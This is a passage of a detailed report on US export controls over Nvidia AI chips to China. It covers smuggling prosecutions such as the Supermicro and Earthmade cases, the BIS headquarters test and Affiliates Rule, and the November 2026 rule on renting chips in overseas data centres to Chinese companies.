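Two other businessmen, Yuan and a man surnamed Gong, did not plead guilty with Hsu, although Click2Houston's wording could suggest that they did. When the US Department of Justice announced the operation in December 2025, both were in custody facing complaints, which are accusations and not evidence.

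The decision that December to allow licensed sales of H200s to China doesn't help Hsu, whose exports took place months earlier.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a former general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

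Reports of the case use two different totals. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says the three conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, beginning around October 2023. According to Dennis, the defendants sold $2.5 billion of technology to an intermediary in Southeast Asia, which then sent $510 million of it, about a fifth, to China, including servers with B200 and H200 chips. The lower figure is the better measure of what prosecutors say reached China.

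In August 2025 Supermicro's own compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at nonworking dummies and the real machines were already in China. That December, according to the indictment, Sun and others were recorded switching serial-number labels the day before a Commerce Department inspection, and Sun then posed as an employee of the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

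If this is true, it weakens the evidence from site visits, which companies often cite in their own defence. Nvidia relied partly on such visits when it said it had found no diversion at Megaspeed. A visitor who counted boxes, or even read their labels, could have been fooled as Supermicro's team allegedly was. Switching on the servers and reading the identifiers stored in the chips would be a much better test.

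Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported the plea from a court filing of 9 October. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, which may be when a version of it became public. Under the agreement, Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

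Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) and has pleaded not guilty. His next court date is 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's plea makes it very likely that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. A trial would examine that question, and Sun's testimony could be central.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, also indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 B300 chips, the same model that RiCloud AI proposed to lease to Agencia. The allegation is among the more specific official claims that Blackwell hardware has reached China.

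### Earthmade Computer

The newest American case is the one that most resembles the Aivres trade geographically. On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), a three-count indictment accuses Lui of smuggling servers to China with false paperwork and through third countries. Dennis gives the route as Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then China, and reports $176 million in wire payments.

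Aivres also flew servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, so shipping servers on that route is very little evidence of smuggling. Prosecutors say they can trace Lui's servers onward from Malaysia and show that Lui planned that second leg, but publicly available evidence traces the servers Aivres sent on that route only as far as Malaysia.

An FBI official quoted in a press release went further, saying that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI technology to the Chinese government. That would be more serious than selling to a private reseller, but no court has tested the claim yet, and published accounts report no plea or verdict.

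### How much hardware the cases account for

Dennis adds up the Supermicro, Earthmade, Texas and Florida cases and gets about $974 million:

510 + 300 + 160 + 3.89 ≈ 974

The total is rough because it includes chips that Hsu tried to export but that never arrived, counts only payments for the Florida case, and leaves out ALX. At $37,500 to $50,000 a chip, it would represent roughly 19,000 to 26,000 chips. Most of the total also rests on allegations. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions, with some guilty pleas and judgments but also one ruling that excluded key evidence.

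Researchers, who cannot seize phones, have traced much less. In a study published in September 2026, C4ADS, the nonprofit that examined ownership records for CBS, found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes, enough to fill seven ordinary AI servers. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than Sharetronic paid for one server.

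Those shipments amount to about 1.4% of the sum in Dennis's four cases, and to less than 2% of the value of Maginfra's server imports from Malaysia. Researchers can find a transaction in public records only if somebody described it accurately enough to recognise, and a competent smuggler avoids doing so. The gap therefore does not mean that prosecutors or reporters have exaggerated. The C4ADS figures are good evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions, but they are almost no help in estimating how many.

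Nobody has a reliable total for smuggling. Prosecutors allege $974 million worth, much less than the $5.6 billion or more that Aivres exported openly in under two years. However, only some of the machines Aivres exported served Chinese customers, and the two figures do not cover exactly the same period.

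## Rules that depend on who owns the buyer

Prosecutors have to prove what an exporter did and knew, but under two BIS rules the need for a licence depends on who runs or owns the recipient. The headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended, depends on how much of a company belongs to organisations on the Entity List.

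A company can fall under one rule and not the other. If INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up behind the Jakarta racks, opened a subsidiary in Singapore, the headquarters test would cover it but the Affiliates Rule would not, because INF Tech was not on the Entity List. A German company owned by a blacklisted trading firm in Dubai would fall under the Affiliates Rule but not the headquarters test.

### The headquarters test

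In October 2023 BIS released three rules updating its first chip controls. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* summarised them the same day. The new chip controls introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Without it, a Chinese technology group could have avoided the ban on shipments to China by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

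The test covers any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It applies regardless of the size of the Chinese stake or whether the recipient is on the Entity List. The Dubai branch of a Shanghai toy maker needs a licence for a B300 server, just as the branch of a defence contractor would.

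### A year of doubt

The headquarters test nearly disappeared by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Because a worldwide requirement would also have covered Chinese subsidiaries, BIS moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips out of its own paragraph and into the new worldwide one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but the worldwide paragraph now also contained the older headquarters requirement.

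Exporters could read the announcement to mean that the headquarters requirement survived, since it was not new, or that the whole worldwide paragraph, including that requirement, might no longer have any practical effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a lack of clarity from May 2025 onwards about which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied.

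BIS moved the licence requirement only for its top class of chips, which includes the H100 and the B300. The requirement for the next class down apparently stayed where it was. As a side effect, an exporter had more reason to doubt that it needed a licence for a B300 than for a much weaker chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on Sunday 31 May 2026 that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, which applies to "all destinations outside the United States". It published the two-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) in what *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls a "rare weekend release". BIS reasoned that its promise not to enforce covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added, and that the headquarters test was older. Hogan Lovells'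 *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets the guidance as covering reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports.

A BIS spokesperson told Tolomia (2026), a reporter at Quartz, that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) took the same view. If they are right, anyone who sent top-class chips without a licence to a Chinese subsidiary abroad during the gap broke the rules, whatever they believed. BIS softened the consequences by telling bona fide data-centre operators they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, and by pointing exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. A criminal case would be difficult, because a defendant could plausibly say that the government had left the requirement in doubt.

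Estimates of how many chips went through the gap are poor. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that America's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year, and that the number was unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relays a claim of "hundreds of thousands" of chips, along with criticism of BIS from the analyst Chris McGuire. At the $43,000 a chip that Indosat paid, even 200,000 chips would have cost about $8.6 billion:

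200,000 × $43,000 = $8.6 billion

That is 50% more than all the exports The New York Times traced to Aivres. It is possible if several large suppliers were involved, but such a large trade would probably have left more documented sales. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the gap could explain a 366% rise in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. Malaysia was building data centres for many kinds of customers in those months, so the rise is weak evidence about any one kind.

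### What counts as a headquarters

The May 2026 guidance does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". Most companies can be classified without definitions, but Yuxing InfoTech, the parent of RiCloud AI, is harder to classify. It is incorporated in Bermuda, listed in Hong Kong and managed partly from Shenzhen.

The choice between Hong Kong and Shenzhen does not matter because, as Morrison Foerster notes, US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. Only Bermuda would give a different answer, but it is a poor candidate because a test based on place of incorporation would miss many of the firms it was written for. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. When US courts decide which state a company belongs to in a lawsuit, they look for the "nerve centre" from which its officers direct the business. If BIS did the same, Yuxing would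 count as Chinese.

It is also unclear who counts as RiCloud AI's "ultimate parent." Yuxing's largest shareholder, Unicorn Resources, owns 29.80%. If a parent must own more than half the shares, Yuxing has no parent and is itself the ultimate parent. If effective control is enough, the chain might continue to Unicorn and then to Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, who owns most of Unicorn but, as a person, has no headquarters. RiCloud AI probably has a Chinese parent on either reading, because the search would stop at Yuxing or at the people who run it.

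Megaspeed is a harder case because its registered parent is in Singapore but a director is reportedly based in Shanghai. A test based on the company register would make Megaspeed Singaporean, while a nerve-centre test might make it Chinese. If it is Chinese, its Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence for every restricted server it imported. The legality of close to $2 billion of shipments could therefore depend on the meaning of a word that the guidance does not define.

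### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the Entity List to a listed organisation and to any branch in the same country that was legally part of it. The restrictions did not normally reach its offices in other countries, such as a Chinese organisation's sales office in Malaysia, or separate companies that it owned. A listed company could respond by founding a new one. BIS would then find the new company and publish a rule adding it to the list, after which the cycle could repeat. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, gives this cycle in its preamble as the main reason for changing the standard.

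The new rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends the Entity List's restrictions to listed organisations' offices in other countries and to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least 50%. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury Department's long-standing rule for financial sanctions, partly because exporters already knew how to apply it.

Stakes held by different listed organisations count together. In the example BIS gives, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C, and listed Company B owns 15%:

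35% + 15% = 50%

Company C is covered, although neither owner has a majority. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to Company C.

The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If Company C owns half of Company D, Company D is covered too, even though Company A's economic share of Company D is only 17.5% (35% × 50%) and the two listed owners together have only 25%. Each company that meets the threshold passes the restrictions on in full, so the rule does not multiply the stakes along the chain.

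This matters for Aivres, which is probably wholly owned by Inspur Electronic, and Inspur Group owns about a third of Inspur Electronic. If Inspur Group were the only listed company in the chain, the restrictions would not extend to Inspur Electronic or Aivres, because 33% is below the threshold. But BIS listed six more Inspur companies in March 2025. If Inspur Electronic was among them, a listed company owns 100% of Aivres, which is above the threshold regardless of Inspur Group's much-quoted 33% stake.

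ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that, according to BIS, the rule does not cover a company that listed organisations control but own less than half of. A large minority stake or shared board members count as a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges the exporter to look further. An exporter who knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping.

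Exporters disliked the rule's strict liability most of all. BIS can penalise a company for an unlicensed export even if the company did not know who owned the customer, though ignorance can reduce the penalty. Compliance officers used to be able to check a customer's name against a published list. That list is no longer complete under the Affiliates Rule, so they have to research shareholders in countries where ownership records may be closed, out of date or false.

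The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. A few days before the suspension was due to end, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, after which the rule returns unless BIS acts again. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce between the two countries. If so, the rule's future depends more on tariff talks than on how well it works.

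### Four transactions

The table shows how both rules apply to four sales of top-class chips. For the Affiliates Rule, it shows what the answer would be if the suspension had ended, because during the suspension the answer is the same for every sale.

| Transaction | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells servers to RiCloud AI in San Jose | Does not apply inside the US | Does not apply | No |
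| RiCloud AI sends servers to a non-Chinese customer in Indonesia | Does not apply to a sale; unclear for a lease | Does not apply | Yes, since 19 November 2026, because of the destination |
| Aivres buys chips in California, with Inspur at 33% | Does not apply inside the US | Does not apply | No |
| Aivres buys chips in California, with Inspur at 51% | Does not apply inside the US | Does not apply | No |

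**Nvidia to RiCloud AI.** RiCloud AI has a Chinese parent, the kind of ownership the headquarters test was written for, but the test does not apply because the servers are staying in the United States. The Affiliates Rule does not apply either, both for that reason and because RiCloud AI is an American company and none of Yuxing's known major shareholders is on the Entity List. If Yuxing had asked Nvidia to deliver the same servers to its Hong Kong office, Nvidia would have needed a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused.

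**RiCloud AI to Indonesia.** Shipping the servers to Indonesia is an export, and RiCloud AI, as the exporter, is responsible for any licence. If it sells the servers outright, who owns RiCloud AI does not matter at this stage, because the headquarters test applies to the company that the chips are for, and an independent Indonesian buyer passes it.

It is less clear how BIS's guidance applies to a lease. The guidance refers to chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. RiCloud AI proposed to lease servers in Indonesia to the whisky importer Agencia. Chips leased to an Indonesian customer are for that customer in the ordinary sense, but RiCloud AI would still own them and could take them back when the lease ended. If RiCloud AI sent servers to its own data centre in Indonesia, the guidance would clearly apply, since the recipient would be a company with a Chinese parent.

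Until 19 November 2026, a sale to an independent Indonesian buyer would therefore have needed no licence. That day, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence for such sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Indonesia. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which had caused the earlier confusion.

The new five-country requirement has an exception for chips going to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the shipment. RiCloud AI could argue that it qualifies because its own headquarters is in San Jose. The wording of BIS's summary might support that argument, even though the company's ultimate parent is Chinese. But it would probably not help RiCloud AI, because BIS added the five-country requirement without removing the headquarters test,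 which would still cover the shipment.

The sale to Aivres takes place in California, so the headquarters test does not apply. Inspur's 33% stake in Aivres is below 50%, so the Affiliates Rule would not cover Aivres even if it were a foreign company. In that case, Aivres would be a customer with a red flag, which a foreign supplier would have to look into.

If Inspur owned 51% of Aivres, the Affiliates Rule would still not restrict sales to Aivres in San Jose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's table explaining the rule has a separate row for American companies that belong to listed ones, which says the rule "does not impose restrictions" on them. The result would be the same at 100%. Inspur's exact stake, which is disputed in the press, therefore doesn't affect whether Nvidia may sell to Aivres there, either under the current rules or with the Affiliates Rule back in force.

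The size of Inspur's stake would matter if Aivres were in Germany. If Inspur owned 51% and the Affiliates Rule were in force, Aivres would need a licence to receive any American item that Inspur needs one for, possibly even office computers, but it would not if Inspur owned 33%. For advanced chips, the headquarters test would cover Aivres at 51% even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. At 33%, coverage would depend on whether a one-third shareholder can be an "ultimate parent". The exemption for US companies also doesn't extend to their foreign subsidiaries. If Aivres opened a subsidiary in Malaysia, the Affiliates Rule would cover it if a listed company indirectly owned at least half of it.

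A company cannot safely avoid either rule by setting up a shell company in the United States. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS has warned that General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing in goods headed for an export violation, applies when a seller has reason to know that the buyer is a front for a listed company. But this depends on what the seller knows, which may be little if the seller asks few questions.

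### How well BIS knows the buyers it licenses

Some people want BIS to require licences for domestic sales to Chinese-owned companies too. The effect would depend on how carefully officials check buyers under the licences they already grant.

Vetting customers matters more than it used to. Weak vetting did little harm when the Bureau of Industry and Security nearly always refused to license advanced chips for China. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license the H200, so approval now depends on what officials can find out about the applicant's customer.

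In November 2026 an investigation of two Chinese companies cleared to buy Nvidia chips found empty offices and unknown addresses. Empty offices do not show that chips were diverted, because servers run in data centres and a company may register its address at an accountant's office, as Megaspeed's parent did. Two companies are also a small sample. But a buyer's address is among the easiest facts to check, far easier than its ultimate ownership or its plans for the hardware. If a buyer that nobody could find was able to get a licence, the reviewers probably checked only documents.

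Requiring licences for domestic sales would give an already depleted export office more applications to review, about companies whose owners are harder to trace.

### The case for licensing domestic sales

The best argument for a domestic licence is that it is hard to justify treating Chinese-owned subsidiaries in the US differently from those abroad. The headquarters test assumes that a Chinese parent can direct what its subsidiary does with a chip, and this is just as true in California. A Yuxing subsidiary in San Jose answers to the same board as one in Kuala Lumpur would, and it can send a server abroad by air.

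At the time of a domestic sale, the government could know where the chips are and who wants them. After the sale, the buyer decides whether to apply for an export licence, and the buyer has the most to gain from not applying. BIS has complained that listed companies create new firms abroad to get round restrictions. The same concern applies to new firms in California, but the Affiliates Rule excludes American subsidiaries.

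Some political rhetoric already goes further than the law. When BIS issued its November 2026 rule, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He was welcoming limits on renting chips abroad and did not propose any on domestic sales. Taken literally, though, his words are hard to reconcile with selling Blackwell servers to a San Jose subsidiary of a blacklisted company.

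### Objections to a domestic licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the power to require a licence for a sale inside the United States. It cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers, none of which describes such a sale. Its November 2026 notice also cites a power to restrict shipments to listed "foreign persons", but a California corporation is a US person under the regulations, whoever owns it. BIS has also historically read the word "export" narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided that they could not download it.

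BIS might find authority in the act's catch-all clause, which allows any other action needed to carry out the act, as long as no other law forbids it. BIS could argue that it cannot stop illegal exports of AI chips without first controlling who buys them at home. A court might accept that argument for a narrow rule about a few buyers with a record of diversion. Using the clause to require a licence for sales between American companies in general would be bold, and Congress would probably have to pass a law.

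The industry has objected to ownership rules mainly because of their cost. In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip makers, asked BIS to delay the Affiliates Rule, to give companies more time and clearer guidance, and to avoid controls that other countries do not share, because these favour foreign competitors. The association was writing about exports, but clear guidance would matter even more for domestic sales, because sellers have never had to ask American customers about their shareholders.

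BIS's own estimate of the burden shows how easily an agency can understate it. It expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each:

245 × 29.4 minutes ≈ 120 hours

That is three working weeks for one person to cover the whole world's trade in American goods. The figure covers filling in the form but not finding out who owns each customer, which accounts for most of the expense. Companies have to check ownership even for customers that turn out to need no licence.

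The wording of a domestic rule would also determine whether it covered the companies that prompted it. A 50% test based on the Entity List would miss RiCloud AI, because Yuxing has no known owner on the list. A 50% test based on Chinese shareholders would be nearly impossible to apply, because scattered investors on the Hong Kong exchange own more than half of Yuxing, and the mix of nationalities among them changes with each day's trading. Copying the headquarters test would cover both RiCloud AI and Aivres, but also a great many other companies. GE Appliances, which makes refrigerators in Kentucky, has belonged to China's Haier since 2016, so it would need a federal licence to put an AI server in its own factory.

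The objection about lawful investment is that the United States lets Chinese companies own businesses on its soil and has a separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, to examine foreign takeovers for security risks. The committee generally has no authority when a foreign company founds a new American business instead of buying an existing one, so it would not ordinarily review a start-up such as RiCloud AI. People who worry about Chinese-owned chip buyers could ask Congress to extend its authority to new businesses. That would at least mean reviewing a company once, when it is set up, rather than treating each purchase as suspect.

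Suspicion based on nationality is a more serious problem than the text of a rule may suggest. The headquarters test applies to companies, not people, so a rule that kept to it would not cover an American business whose founder was born in China. But officials and sellers who fear strict liability tend to rely on a surname, a degree from a Chinese university or a relative in Shenzhen, because these are quicker to find than a share register. Coverage of RiCloud AI has already given more space to the chief executive's military college than to the company's accounts, which are much better evidence of what it could buy.

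The criminal cases give little support for screening buyers by ownership. Prosecutors did not base any of the five smuggling cases on a Chinese parent company. A licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers would have let through most or all of the sales in those cases, and a smuggler willing to invent a customer in Singapore can also avoid the requirement by finding an American to hold the shares. Prosecutions are a skewed sample, since people who own their companies openly have less need to commit crimes, but they are the best evidence available about who smuggles chips.

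A domestic licence would also add less now than it would have a year ago. Aivres built its trade with Southeast Asia when exports to independent buyers in Malaysia and Indonesia needed no licence. They now need one, so the government can review those exports before the servers leave, if the exporter is honest. Against dishonest exporters, a duty to report large domestic sales to companies with Chinese parents might be more useful than a licence. BIS already accepts reports in place of licences for American-owned recipients in the five high-risk countries. A report would give investigators a serial number and a first address to start from, and would burden GE Appliances much less than a licence, though BIS would still need the staff to read it.

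## Rules on renting chips to Chinese companies

The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule both depend on who receives a chip, so a Chinese AI company can avoid both by renting time on chips in somebody else's data centre, as INF Tech did in Jakarta. US export rules mostly allowed this until 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring a licence to supply chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

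### Why a rented chip is nearly as useful

An AI developer can train a model on rented chips without having them on site. Its engineers send their code and data to the data centre, then start the job and monitor it from their own office. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the engineers download them when training finishes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The developer can then run the model on any suitable chips, including Chinese ones.

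A company that rents chips depends on their owner, who can raise the price or end the contract. But this is a modest drawback for a company that cannot legally buy the best chips. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese developers have reason to exaggerate the harm while BIS is still taking comments on the rule, but losing the chips would probably do some harm.

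### Why shipment controls left renting open

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The regulations control items, and renting out a chip's computing capacity over a network does not move the chip.

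In the Select Committee on the CCP's statement on the new rule, John Moolenaar referred to loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". BIS had twice confirmed in writing that the law allowed what the Chinese companies were doing, so "loophole" is a fair word for the effect but can wrongly suggest that they were evading the law.

In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, as published in the Federal Register, requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parents have their headquarters there. The buyer must also screen its customers to keep unauthorised users off the chips. These conditions apply only to companies seeking a licence under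 that policy, so a supplier that needed no licence to ship to Malaysia did not have to list remote users.

### The chips and the threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS officials will now have to interpret and enforce wording they did not write.

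The rule covers the advanced chips that BIS already controls, such as the H100, H200 and B300, and the servers that contain them. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, when it is sold separately. Foreign-made products are usually exempt from US controls if they contain only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a covered chip is still subject to the rule when it is built into a foreign-made server.

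A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or others that the headquarters test covers. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the yardstick BIS uses for single chips, added up across all the chips involved. The H100 and H200 score about 15,800 each and the B300 more than 50,000:

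- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 240 B300s, at most

A Chinese customer can therefore rent up to about 30 servers of B300s without exceeding the limit. The 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta would be far over it, and so would the 300 servers that RiCloud AI proposed to lease to Agencia, if Agencia sublet them to Chinese companies.

The threshold measures how fast the chips can calculate, not how much work they do in total, so a patient customer can get a lot done beneath it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. On 760 chips that would take about five months:

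2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours

V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest models need far more computing power. The rule allows useful research and the training of smaller models, but a developer that stayed under the threshold would struggle to keep up with the leading laboratories.

"Commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same security threat. But a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and, later that day, to train a language model.

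### Who must apply

The exporter is responsible at the time of shipment, as usual. For example, Aivres has to apply for a licence if it sells servers to a Malaysian operator that it knows has already signed a large Chinese customer. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

An operator can also take on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrive. An in-country transfer can be a change in either who uses an item or how it is used. Under the new rule, starting to supply a Chinese company above the threshold counts as a change in use, even if the server is not moved or altered. The owner or operator must then get a licence, whether or not it took part in the original export.

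This is the rule's most important legal step, because it lets BIS regulate rental contracts without claiming that computing power is an export. Wiley's lawyers think BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption against shipping the most powerful chips to China. For example, it could approve or refuse a Chinese customer depending on whether the customer fully explains its work. It is unclear how many applications BIS will approve.

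### Existing contracts

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that operators risk restrictions on their next chip delivery more than a penalty for their current contract. One likely reason is that if a customer keeps using the chips as before, there may be no new transfer for BIS to license. An operator with no plans to buy more American chips would have less to fear, but few AI data centres are in that position.

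BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so operators have to prepare applications before they know whether it will change the threshold or the exemption. They also need a decision by the deadline from an office that has lost much of its staff.

There is also some doubt about whether earlier deals were lawful. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as significant but contestable. If BIS argued that chips bought to serve a particular Chinese tenant had always been "for" that tenant under the test, deals such as the one in Jakarta would look less clearly lawful than lawyers thought at the time. But the 2009 and 2014 opinions would give the companies a strong defence.

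BIS also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

### Data centres in the United States

The rule almost certainly does not cover a data centre in the United States, mainly because a delivery to San Jose is not an export and a change of customer there is not an in-country transfer, which must take place in a foreign country. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers", and its stated purpose concerns computing power in foreign ones. However, its background section refers to data centres "wherever located", which could be read to include San Jose.

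Oddly, this rule would let RiCloud AI fill a building in San Jose with B300s and rent them all to a company in Shanghai without a licence, while an independent operator in Norway would need one to do the same. American authorities can at least inspect a building in San Jose and subpoena its owner, which is harder in Johor. But the rule mainly concerns what Chinese companies do with the computing power, which does not depend on where the chips are.

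### A data centre with five customers

Suppose an independent operator in Japan, where BIS has no general licence requirement for these chips, has 1,000 B300s and rents them to five customers. The table uses a score of 50,000 for each chip, slightly below its real score.

| Customer | Chips | Processing performance | Counts towards the 12 million? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Japanese carmaker | 500 | 25 million | No |
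| Shanghai AI start-up | 160 | 8 million | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen games company | 120 | 6 million | Yes, because of its parent |
| Hangzhou online shop, for product recommendations | 120 | 6 million | No, exempt |
| Singapore reseller of computing power | 100 | 5 million | Only the part its Chinese customers use |

The start-up and the games company together use 14 million, which is over the threshold, but neither exceeds it alone. Whether the operator needs a licence therefore depends on whether "aggregate" means the total across customers or the total for each one. The rule's background section refers to access for "an entity", while its summary and Morrison Foerster's analysis refer to "companies". A cautious operator would add the customers together, since otherwise ten Chinese companies could fill a data centre with 2,400 B300s without anyone needing a licence.

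The rule covers indirect access, so if the reseller rents all its chips to the same Shanghai start-up, the start-up has 13 million and the operator is over the threshold on either reading. The operator has to ask who the reseller's customers are, and it may not get a truthful answer.

If the online shop starts training a chatbot on its chips, it loses the exemption and adds another 6 million. The operator might not notice, because this doesn't require moving a server or signing a new contract.

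Moving the games company to a second site would help only if the two sites were separate, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that operate as a single system by sharing work and data over a network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company could also rent a little computing power from each of several unrelated operators. That would work well for running finished models, because separate chips can handle separate requests, but much less well for training, in which thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

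In Malaysia, the same operator would need a licence to receive new chips even if all its customers were Japanese.

### Nscale's contracts with Chinese companies

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring (SG), a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that Nscale had signed a deal with Spring for chips at a data centre in Norway. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

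Under the headquarters test, a supplier would have needed a licence to send those B200s to Spring, but Spring could rent them from Nscale. Each B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 36,000:

2,000 × 36,000 = 72 million

That is six times the new threshold. Nscale would need a licence to continue after February unless Spring uses enough of the chips for recommendations. The exemption matters most to ByteDance, because TikTok's success depends on recommending videos, but ByteDance also develops large language models. Nscale would have to know how Spring divides its work between recommendations and language models.

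Nscale's leasing agreements with Chinese companies reportedly total about $3 billion. Even at $69,000 per chip, the higher of the two prices in the Aivres deals, 2,000 chips would cost about $138 million. Several years of rent, electricity and support would add to that, but hardly enough to reach $3 billion. Most of the $3 billion is probably for other hardware, perhaps including some that Nscale has not yet installed. If so, the rule threatens future business worth much more than the Norwegian contract.

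### The disputed Moonshot documents

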